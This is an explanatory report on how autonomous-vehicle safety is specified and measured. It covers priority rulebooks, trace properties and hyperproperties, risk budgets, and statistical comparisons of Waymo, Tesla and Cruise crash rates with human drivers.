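*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled conflicting rules. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to a possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. Every rule is therefore a metric, but unlike a crash rate, which summarises a fleet, it measures a single manoeuvre.

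How violations are scored matters because the car may have to break the rule. If a speed limit of 45 km/h scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score whether it does so by a little or a lot. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying this time by the highest excess speed.

In a fully ranked rulebook, the planner compares the possible paths on the top rule first and moves down a rule only to break a tie. The three robotaxis behind the double-parked van might score as follows, with the most important rule at the top:

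| Rule | Waits for the van to leave | Lets the cyclist go, then passes | Squeezes past the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (impact speed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave a cyclist 1.5 m (shortfall) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 m |
| Do not stay blocked for over 2 minutes (excess) | 9 min | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line (time across it) | 0 | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Arrive on time (delay) | 11 min | 1 min | 0 |

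All three robotaxis tie on collisions. The one that squeezes past drops out on the second rule and the one that waits drops out on the third, so the one that lets the cyclist go first wins. Ranking the same rules differently changes how the car drives. If the solid line ranks above the blockage, the robotaxi that waits wins, and if punctuality comes second, the one that squeezes past wins.

In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, the order of two rules changed how their planner passed a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planner crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

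A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. If the rules against blockage and crossing the solid line are unranked, neither waiting nor passing behind the cyclist counts as better, and the developer may choose either. Squeezing past is still worse than both. A regulator could therefore rank only the rules whose order matters to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers.

The most troubling experiment by Censi and colleagues involves a crash that the car cannot avoid. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when its planner suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If avoiding a collision that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding one that somebody else causes,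 it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues present this second ranking as a way to capture the idea behind RSS. It lets a company reduce its liability by accepting a harder crash, which supports their view that engineers should not set such priorities.

At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including those about not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A complete ranking settles every conflict between two rules without a separate exception for each pair, although someone still has to check that the results are sensible.

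*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) argues that a rulebook can serve as the functional specification that safety engineers need for a car's path planning. It can rank the available paths in any scenario, including unforeseen ones. Because it scores only what an outside observer could see, it works equally well for hand-written and learned software. A rulebook therefore gives a checkable answer in every scenario, which is half of what a full specification must do. It is less certain that people would want that answer. The rulebook above has no rule about wheelchair ramps, so it would send the robotaxi past a van whose passenger was about to come down a ramp, as long as the planner did not expect a collision.

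Collin and colleagues assume perfect information, and the table shows how much this simplifies the problem. When the robotaxi reaches the van, nobody knows whether the driver will be back in one minute or eleven. A planner therefore has to rank predicted outcomes, although a tester can rank the actual ones afterwards.

### Planners that use ranked rules

Strict ranking of rules can give absurd results when violations are measured on a continuous scale. If room for cyclists ranks above punctuality, a path that leaves a cyclist one millimetre more room wins even if it makes the passenger ten minutes late. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same offence and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much worse one. If the bands are wide, however, two paths can tie on a rule even though one is slightly worse,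 and a less important rule can then favour the worse path.

Halder and colleagues ranked 12 rules for their tests on traffic scenarios. Staying in the lane came sixth, passenger comfort eleventh and keeping to the schedule last. Applied literally, this order would keep a robotaxi behind a double-parked van until the van moved. In the paper's introductory example, progress ranks above staying in the lane, so the car drives round the obstacle. Halder and colleagues also recommend that a human operator or an automatic checker approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car should fall back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

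The main alternative to a strict ranking is a weighted score, in which a large enough gain on a minor rule can outweigh a small violation of a major one. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses weights so far apart that they usually produce the same result as a ranking. Its planner sorts rules into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and replans ten times a second. Each time, it records how far the car is predicted to break each rule, so that an engineer can later see which rules were compromised and why. Even avoiding a collision is a heavily weighted preference in this design, and only the limits on steering, acceleration and speed are absolute.

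In simulations of 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower than that of a replay of the human driver. But its compliance was 2.9 points lower for keeping off surfaces a car cannot cross, 2.3 lower for the speed limit and 2.1 lower for staying on the drivable part of the road, mostly in difficult scenes where its path differed most from the human's. A specification with 16 separate rules makes it possible to detect these failures, which do not show up in the average.

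### Worst cases and timid driving

The most common criticism of formal safety rules is that a car that prepares for the worst case drives too cautiously. Mobileye itself gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. The safest car would crawl in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out between them, but no human drives like that, and the car would block the street. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their formula. If b_max is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the 43-metre gap grows to 68 metres.

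Even ordinary parameter values can require a large gap. For two cars facing each other, RSS requires enough distance for both to stop. Suppose the robotaxi pulls out round the van at 30 km/h while a car approaches at 50 km/h. With the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 4 m/s² for the robotaxi and 3 m/s² for the other car, the two must be at least 63 metres apart. Together they cover another 80 metres while the robotaxi is in the opposite lane, so it needs a gap of 143 metres before it pulls out. A human driver would often accept less. If the robotaxi did too, the cars would come within 63 metres of each other while it was beside the van. The proper response would then be for both to brake to a halt, leaving the robotaxi on the wrong side of the road.

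On a busy motorway, other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. Each time one does, the car has to drop back to restore the distance.

Automated cars can respond faster than people, which shortens the gap they need. In the RSS example, a car that takes a full second to respond needs a gap about 19 metres longer than one that takes half a second. Maierhofer and colleagues expect such short response times to let automated cars follow traffic rules strictly without disturbing the flow of traffic. Mobileye and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want regulators to choose less cautious parameters. This shortens the gaps further, but more real events then fall outside the assumptions of the proof. For example, a regulator who sets b_max at 8 m/s² accepts that the guarantee does not cover a front car that brakes at 10.5 m/s².

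The case for formal rules is strongest where this choice is easy to make and check. A tester can measure a following distance on a single drive, before anyone is hurt, and apply the same limit after every software update. A crash rate becomes informative only after many miles, and those miles may be a poor guide to how the car drives after an update. Formal rules are much less useful for deciding when to edge out into traffic that never leaves a gap of 143 metres, because the car then needs another driver to slow down and let it in.

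## How a metric differs from a specification

A limit of two crashes per million miles applies to all of a fleet's drives together, unlike a rule about following distance, which applies to each drive separately. No single drive can show that the fleet exceeds the limit, even if it ends in a crash, because the limit allows some crashes. Computer scientists have precisely defined the difference between these two kinds of requirement.

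### Properties of trips and properties of fleets

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a computer system as the set of all its possible executions, each recorded as a sequence of states called a trace. For a robotaxi, a trace could record one trip, with the position and speed of everything nearby at every tenth of a second. The system is then the set of all trips the software could produce.

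A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system T satisfies the trace property P if all its traces are in that set:

T ⊆ P

"Leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres" is a trace property. If the software passes a cyclist at 30 centimetres on a single trip, it does not comply, even if ten thousand other trips are good. The US brake standard requires only one good stop out of six, so the trace there is the whole series of six stops.

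A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, and T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T is one of them:

T ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider use the response time of a computer service as an example. Requiring the mean response time to be under one second in each execution is a trace property, because every execution passes or fails by itself. If the limit applies instead to the mean over all executions, it is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A limit on a fleet's crash rate is also a hyperproperty. A limit on an average within each trip, such as "no more than two hard brakes per ten kilometres on any trip", is still a trace property, because a single trip can violate it.

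No finite set of observations can refute a limit on the mean time of all executions, because the unobserved ones may be fast enough to bring the mean down. A fleet with a limit of two crashes per million miles might have five in its first million. If its true rate were exactly two and crashes were independent, it would have five or more in about one million-mile period out of 19. More miles at the observed rate would make bad luck a less plausible explanation, so a regulator could gradually become confident that the fleet exceeds the limit.

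Trace properties cannot express that an event is rare. A fleet that crashes once in a hundred million miles and one that crashes once in a thousand miles both break the rule "never crash", so judging which is safer requires their crash rates.

### From a ranking to a requirement

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define a performance metric as a function J that assigns a number to a driving policy π, the policy being whatever determines how the car acts in each state:

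J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Here τ is a trip, G(τ) is its score and E is the average over the trips the policy would produce. The metric ranks policies by J, with higher values being better. It doesn't determine whether any policy is acceptable, so even the top-ranked one could be too dangerous for public roads.

An acceptance threshold turns the ranking into a requirement, for example that J(π) must be at least c. The requirement applies to the fleet as a whole, not to individual trips. Someone has to choose c, because it cannot be derived from measurements of the fleet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes a calculation that starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 per year. It takes one twentieth of that rate and spreads it over 400 hours of driving a year, which gives a permitted risk of one death in 40 million hours. Using one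 tenth instead would double the permitted risk, and crash data cannot be used to determine which fraction is right.

The table compares a traditional requirement with a limit on an aggregate metric.

| | Requirement for each trip | Limit on an aggregate metric |
|---|---|---|
| One bad trip | Proves that the car does not comply | Uses up part of an allowance |
| Good trips | Cannot offset a bad one | Can offset bad ones |
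| Targets for components | Follow from the car's physics and design | Follow from probabilities and assumptions about them |
| Cause of a failure | Often clear from which requirement the car broke | Not visible in the total |
| Evidence before launch | Tests can reveal violations, and a proof can sometimes rule them out | Developers can only predict the result |
| Guidance for developers | Describes behaviour | Describes a result |

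### Offsetting bad trips with good ones

Suppose a fleet has 15 crashes in 6 million miles of city driving and one in 4 million miles on quiet motorways. Its overall rate is 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is below a limit of two. If the company closes its motorway service, the rate rises to 2.5 and the fleet breaks the limit, although no trip has become more dangerous. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that removing some of a system's behaviours can never break a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. A company over the limit could also comply by adding easy miles.

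Fewer crashes for one group of road users can also offset more crashes for another. A software update that prevents five rear-end collisions and causes five collisions with cyclists leaves the crash rate unchanged. Under a requirement to avoid hitting cyclists, the first of the new collisions would count as a failure.

This is not always an argument against metrics. Most people would want an update that prevents fifty crashes and causes one of a new kind, but a regulator who refused every new kind of failure would block it.

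### Dividing a target among components

*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how engineers divide a traditional requirement. An unmanned vehicle follows roadworks along the hard shoulder of a motorway at up to 10 km/h. One of its safety goals is to keep a safe distance from the left lane marking so that it doesn't drift into traffic. This goal becomes a minimum distance of 0.28 metres for the vehicle and a maximum overshoot of 0.28 metres for the steering controller. An engineer can test the overshoot on the controller alone.

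Developers can divide a limit on harm too, but they need probabilities to do it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how ISO 21448, the standard on shortcomings in intended behaviour, derives an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour from an acceptable rate of harm. For example, a developer might accept one serious injury per 10 million hours from braking for no reason. If another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions cause a serious injury, then one in 20,000 needless brakings causes a serious injury. The car may therefore brake needlessly once every 500 hours, which is much easier to test than one injury in 10 million hours.

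*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of calculation to perception software. It treats the limit on crashes as a "risk budget" and divides it among the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash. For each situation, it multiplies how often the situation arises by how often the error then occurs and how often the error leads to a crash.

In an example from Salay and colleagues, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. A detector checks for the stopped car ten times a second, and a tracking module loses it after nine missed frames in a row. Losing it for another five frames could cause a crash, so a crash requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. On test data, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. Salay and colleagues treat the misses as independent, add a margin for sampling error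 and assume that 14 misses always cause a crash. This gives at most one crash per 10,000 approaches, or one per 5,000 kilometres if there is an approach every 500 metres.

Nobody would accept such a rate, but it is an upper bound, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, for which the researchers had only 67 frames. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem because it can make the estimate too low. Salay and colleagues note that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand were missed in every frame, the share of missed frames would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but crashes could be ten times as frequent as the supposed upper bound. The calculation also assumes that every other component works as designed.

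### Tracing a failure to its cause

With the brake specification, an engineer can trace a failed test back to the requirement and the hazard behind it. A rise in a fleet's crash rate from 1.5 to 2.5 per million miles doesn't identify its cause, which could be perception, planning, a software update or a month of wet weather.

People who test automated driving complain about this. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues designed a 107-question survey with the help of four professionals. They sent 5,200 emails to addresses collected from the code-sharing site GitHub and received 206 responses, many incomplete. They kept 90 and added ten from a pilot among their own contacts. Of these 100 respondents, 59% worked at research institutes.

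In answers to open follow-up questions, 30% of respondents (apparently 22 of 73) said comprehensive testing criteria were lacking, especially for tests of the whole system. More wanted a greater variety of rare situations (59%) or simulations closer to real roads (51%). One respondent wrote that results are easy to get from system-level testing, but "it is hard to find what part went wrong". Another pointed out that a car can achieve a low collision rate in tests by driving too conservatively, for example by braking hard so often that it risks being hit from behind.

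The respondents volunteered, and most were researchers, so the survey can't show how common these complaints are in companies that run robotaxis. The difficulty exists regardless of who was surveyed, because a single number for the whole car contains no information about its parts. A company can still investigate each crash using the car's recordings, but it is less likely to trace the crash to one faulty part if the stack is a single learned model.

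### Evidence before launch

Traditional requirements have an advantage before launch because testers can catch a violation on a test track. Confirming compliance is much harder, since a car that has passed 10,000 cyclists at a safe distance may still pass the next one too closely. Only a proof can rule this out, and the proof for RSS does so within its assumptions. With a crash rate, evidence for or against compliance accumulates as the fleet drives, and a long record can make a regulator confident that the fleet complies.

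But that record does not exist before launch. A crash rate depends on the streets and the traffic as well as the software, so developers have to predict it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo does this for a new release. The company predicts a rate from real and simulated collisions and near-collisions and compares it with a human benchmark. It then introduces the release gradually, with a cap on the fleet's mileage, and checks the prediction against results on the road.

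The predicted rate is one of twelve criteria. Others include requirements with explicit tests to pass, and traffic conflicts that Waymo grades in groups. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between aggregate measures and judgements of single events a "false choice" and say both are necessary. They also say nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one figure, so senior staff weigh the results together. A single event can block a release despite good averages, and this has happened. All of this is the company's own account, and the paper leaves out the targets, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

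### What the developer has to build

Textbooks on artificial intelligence advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes and to leave open how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving software with rewards and judged that 13 ignored this advice. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. A metric that measures only outcomes avoids such mistakes.

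A metric also allows solutions that a detailed requirement would rule out. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. This is a hazard for a human driver who expects the brakes to work normally. An automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and keep a longer distance, so it may not need a fixed minimum braking capacity to be safe.

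The disadvantage is that a limit of two crashes per million miles does not help a developer decide what a robotaxi should do behind a double-parked van. Engineers still have to turn the limit into requirements for sensors, software and brakes. This shifts some of the work of specification from the regulator to the developer, whose requirements the public may never see.

### A budget for accidents

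Warg and colleagues propose a way to write safety requirements as frequencies, which they call a quantitative risk norm. Instead of listing hazards first, as Becker and colleagues did for the brake, they start from the harm. They divide it into consequence classes, ranging from a frightened pedestrian to a death, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then sort all possible incidents into types, such as hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and estimate how often each type leads to each consequence. The norm is met if

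Σₖ f(j, k) ≤ F(j) for every class j

where f(j, k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the limit for that class.

Here is a small budget with invented numbers, all per 100 million kilometres:

| Incident type | Incidents | Light injury | Moderate or severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
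| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–70 km/h | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Any other incident | 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 15 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| Limit | – | 10 | 4 | 0.3 |

The first row uses Warg and colleagues' illustrative split of 70% light and 30% worse injuries. The budget exceeds the limit for moderate or severe injuries by 0.1. The developer could meet the norm by reducing slow collisions from 8 to 7, which lowers the total for these injuries to 3.8, or by reducing faster ones from 2 to 1.8, which lowers it to 3.98 and also prevents some deaths. If the developer chooses the first option, the safety goal for this type of incident is to keep slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists below 7 per 100 million kilometres.

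With separate limits for each severity class, developers cannot make up for more deaths with fewer light injuries, as they could under a plain crash rate. Similar trade-offs are still possible within a class. Warg and colleagues warn that if children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults, a developer could meet the limit on deaths even though all the victims were children. A separate incident type for children would prevent this, but only if someone thought to add it.

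The main advantage of the norm is that it can cover every incident. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren) recommends a category for all "other" losses, like the third row above. Even a collision with a kind of vehicle not yet invented would belong there. It's less clear how engineers would design a car to avoid "other" incidents. Gyllenhammar and colleagues want the car to estimate the probability of each kind of loss as it drives and adjust its behaviour, for instance by allowing for an animal that might run into the road. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this works for all kinds of loss or at the full complexity of an automated car.

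Warg and colleagues expect objections to a document that states how many people a car may kill or injure per hour of operation. They answer that existing standards already accept such risks without stating them as frequencies. Stating the frequency at least lets other people dispute it.

### Two fleets with the same crash rate

Two hypothetical fleets each drive 10 million miles a year and have 20 crashes. The first fleet's crashes have nothing in common, and every mile carries the same one-in-500,000 risk of a crash. The second fleet crashes only when a low trailer is standing across its lane. It meets one every 500,000 miles and hits it every time.

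Both fleets meet a limit of two crashes per million miles, and both fail the rule "never hit anything". A requirement to stop for a stationary trailer does separate them, though someone would have had to think of trailers before writing the test. On a track, the second fleet's cars fail it on every run, while the first fleet's almost always pass.

The second fleet's developer can probably find the cause after a few crashes, and one repair could prevent nearly all the rest, whereas the first fleet's crashes have no common cause to repair. If both fleets move to a port where such trailers are ten times as common, the second fleet's rate rises to 20 crashes per million miles while the first fleet's stays at two. The risk from the second fleet also falls mostly on people who live or work near trailers. A regulator who knows about the fault and lets the cars keep driving knows how the next crash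 will happen, even though the fleet is within its limit.

A metric that counts crashes per encounter with a trailer can also separate the two fleets, because it gives 100% for the second fleet and almost zero for the first. Like the track test, it requires somebody to have singled out trailers. An investigator would get that idea from twenty crash reports that all mention a trailer, but a regulator who receives only the overall crash rate would have no reason to consider trailers.

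## Safety as a measured rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, so it depends on which crashes and which miles are counted. From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Reports to NHTSA describe 372 crashes on public roads during those miles, or 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. These rates are not directly comparable, because companies had to report even slight contact, while the human figure includes only crashes that the police recorded. When researchers removed the incidents too trivial for a police report, Waymo's rate fell to 1.28, about a third of the human rate.

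### Which events count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made this comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They began with 1,692 reports from all the companies that run such cars. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped 239 in which a human was driving, the car was on private property, or the event did not amount to a crash, such as a parking barrier coming down on the car. They also dropped two that had no usable description.

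The researchers read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. A deployed airbag always counted as a reason to report, but a complaint of pain generally did not if the person then left the scene. The researchers included both the 80 incidents they marked "yes" and the 79 they marked "maybe". Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these 159, of which 39 were "maybe". With only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 0.50 instead of 1.28. The size of the rate therefore depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, but it is below the human rate either way.

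A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page on which the company publishes its crash data, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. This comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 instead makes robotaxis look 70% worse than they are compared with human drivers.

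Counting only severe collisions makes a safety rate more relevant but leaves a smaller sample. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Such minor collisions are frequent enough to count within weeks, but they reveal little about the risk of death. Serious injuries matter far more, but a fleet may drive tens of millions of miles between them.

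### The insurance institute's results

Teoh and colleagues took data on human drivers' crashes from state police databases for the urban areas where Waymo operated. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use and where 22% of the human drivers' crashes happened. They took the human drivers' mileage from federal statistics and Waymo's mileage from the company.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
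|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Chance affects all these counts. If crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate of λ per million miles, the probability of exactly k crashes in m million miles is

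P(k) = e^(−λm) · (λm)^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for λ starts at the rate that would produce 64 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and ends at the rate that would produce 64 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These limits correspond to 49.3 and 81.7 expected crashes. Dividing by 49.957 million miles gives an interval from 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, well below 4.06.

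For Austin's two crashes, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.4 to 13. The cars there could have been eight times safer than human drivers or nearly four times more dangerous, so the 4% figure doesn't show which were safer. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

San Francisco's smaller gap needs a different explanation, because 25 crashes are enough to be informative. The city's robotaxis crashed only a little more often than those elsewhere, but its human drivers had about half as many recorded crashes as those in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the lower human figure. If the San Francisco area's drivers really crashed as often as those in Los Angeles, Waymo's rate would be 61% lower than theirs instead of 35%.

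Waymo drove relatively more in San Francisco than people did, but this hardly affects the overall figure. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes against 64 actual ones, a reduction of 67%. The effect of the mix of streets within each city is harder to check. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The miles driven at each speed limit would show how much of the gap in crash rates comes from the roads, but nobody has published them.

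### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. In September Waymo announced that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its page gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
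| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

To account for under-reporting of human crashes, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS removed Waymo crashes that a human would not have reported. Waymo instead keeps its own injury crashes and raises the human rate. It divides the recorded human rate by 0.68 because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human injury benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is reasonable, but a national estimate may not fit each city.

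Waymo also weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive, because dense neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. This is fairer than using a city-wide average. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The correction for under-reporting accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from location, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busiest streets, where its cars drive.

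Much of Waymo's estimate that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes depends on that benchmark. Calculating from the city figures, about 500 of these are in San Francisco. The reduction across the other four cities is still 73%, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes does not depend on the choice of benchmark.

Other methods give similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison by Waymo researchers, over 7.1 million miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. All these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a fair picture of how people drive, but caution that a car can beat such a benchmark without being "safe".

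### Blame and empty seats

Both comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes. A company could count only those ten, or 0.2 per million miles, and claim a 95% reduction from the human rate of 4.06, even though the human rate also includes crashes in which someone else hit the driver. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises comparisons that count only at-fault crashes or paid insurance claims.

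Liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible, can be a fair measure of safety if they are filtered the same way for both groups being compared. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Because this evidence does not depend on police reports, it is a useful check on the other studies.

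Crashes that someone else caused are also worth counting, because a robotaxi that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and the driver who hit it will often be legally at fault. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often, and the second difference could be due to chance. On Waymo's own page, front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes. These figures cannot show whether the robotaxis' braking contributed to the crashes, but a rate that excluded them would miss any contribution it made.

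Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the vehicles. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This benefits the public but is not a sign of better driving. Empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference in injury rates, though, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

### How many miles are enough

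In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. Suppose that the probability of a death in any given mile is F. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−Fn)

If this probability is 5% or less at the human death rate, a fleet with no deaths can claim with 95% confidence to be safer than that. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 and solving for n gives

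n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / F

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Most fleets will have a death sooner or later, which increases the distance they must drive to demonstrate safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the figure was 161 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before selling their cars.

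The human benchmark has barely changed since. NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which would make the distance 272 million miles. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would make the distance 303 million miles.

Waymo's mileage has almost reached the original target, but the formula no longer applies, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Local television reporter Bigad Shaban called it the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and according to Boing Boing (2025) a second driver then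 struck the motorcyclist and fled. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into a Waymo's path. The law firm Reyes Law lists three fatal crashes through that month and found no proof that a Waymo caused a death.

With one death, the 3.00 in the formula becomes 4.74, and with two it becomes 6.30. A fleet with two deaths therefore needs 578 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still much less than 11 billion miles. If the fleet's true death rate were a fifth of the human one, it would have an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer in that distance. The billions of miles in Kalra and Paddock's report come from assuming that the cars would be only slightly safer than people.

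The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's record, because it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved and includes motorways. The data in Teoh and colleagues' study allow a closer comparison. On the streets they examined, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's fleet had been in two by the end of June 2026. If Waymo's underlying rate were the same as the human rate, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The evidence on deaths is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% standard, and the human figures come from slightly different years and do not cover Atlanta. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has too few miles.

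### Other companies

Self-driving car companies in the United States must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes for driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but they didn't have the mileage to calculate a rate.

Tesla has released enough data for a rough estimate of its robotaxis' crash rate. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) takes its count of 14 from the company's filings. Fortune (2026) put the distance at about 800,000 miles, which makes 17.5 crashes per million miles. It compared this rate with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for Tesla drivers, which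 would make the robotaxis about four times worse. It also used an estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American, which would make them about eight times worse.

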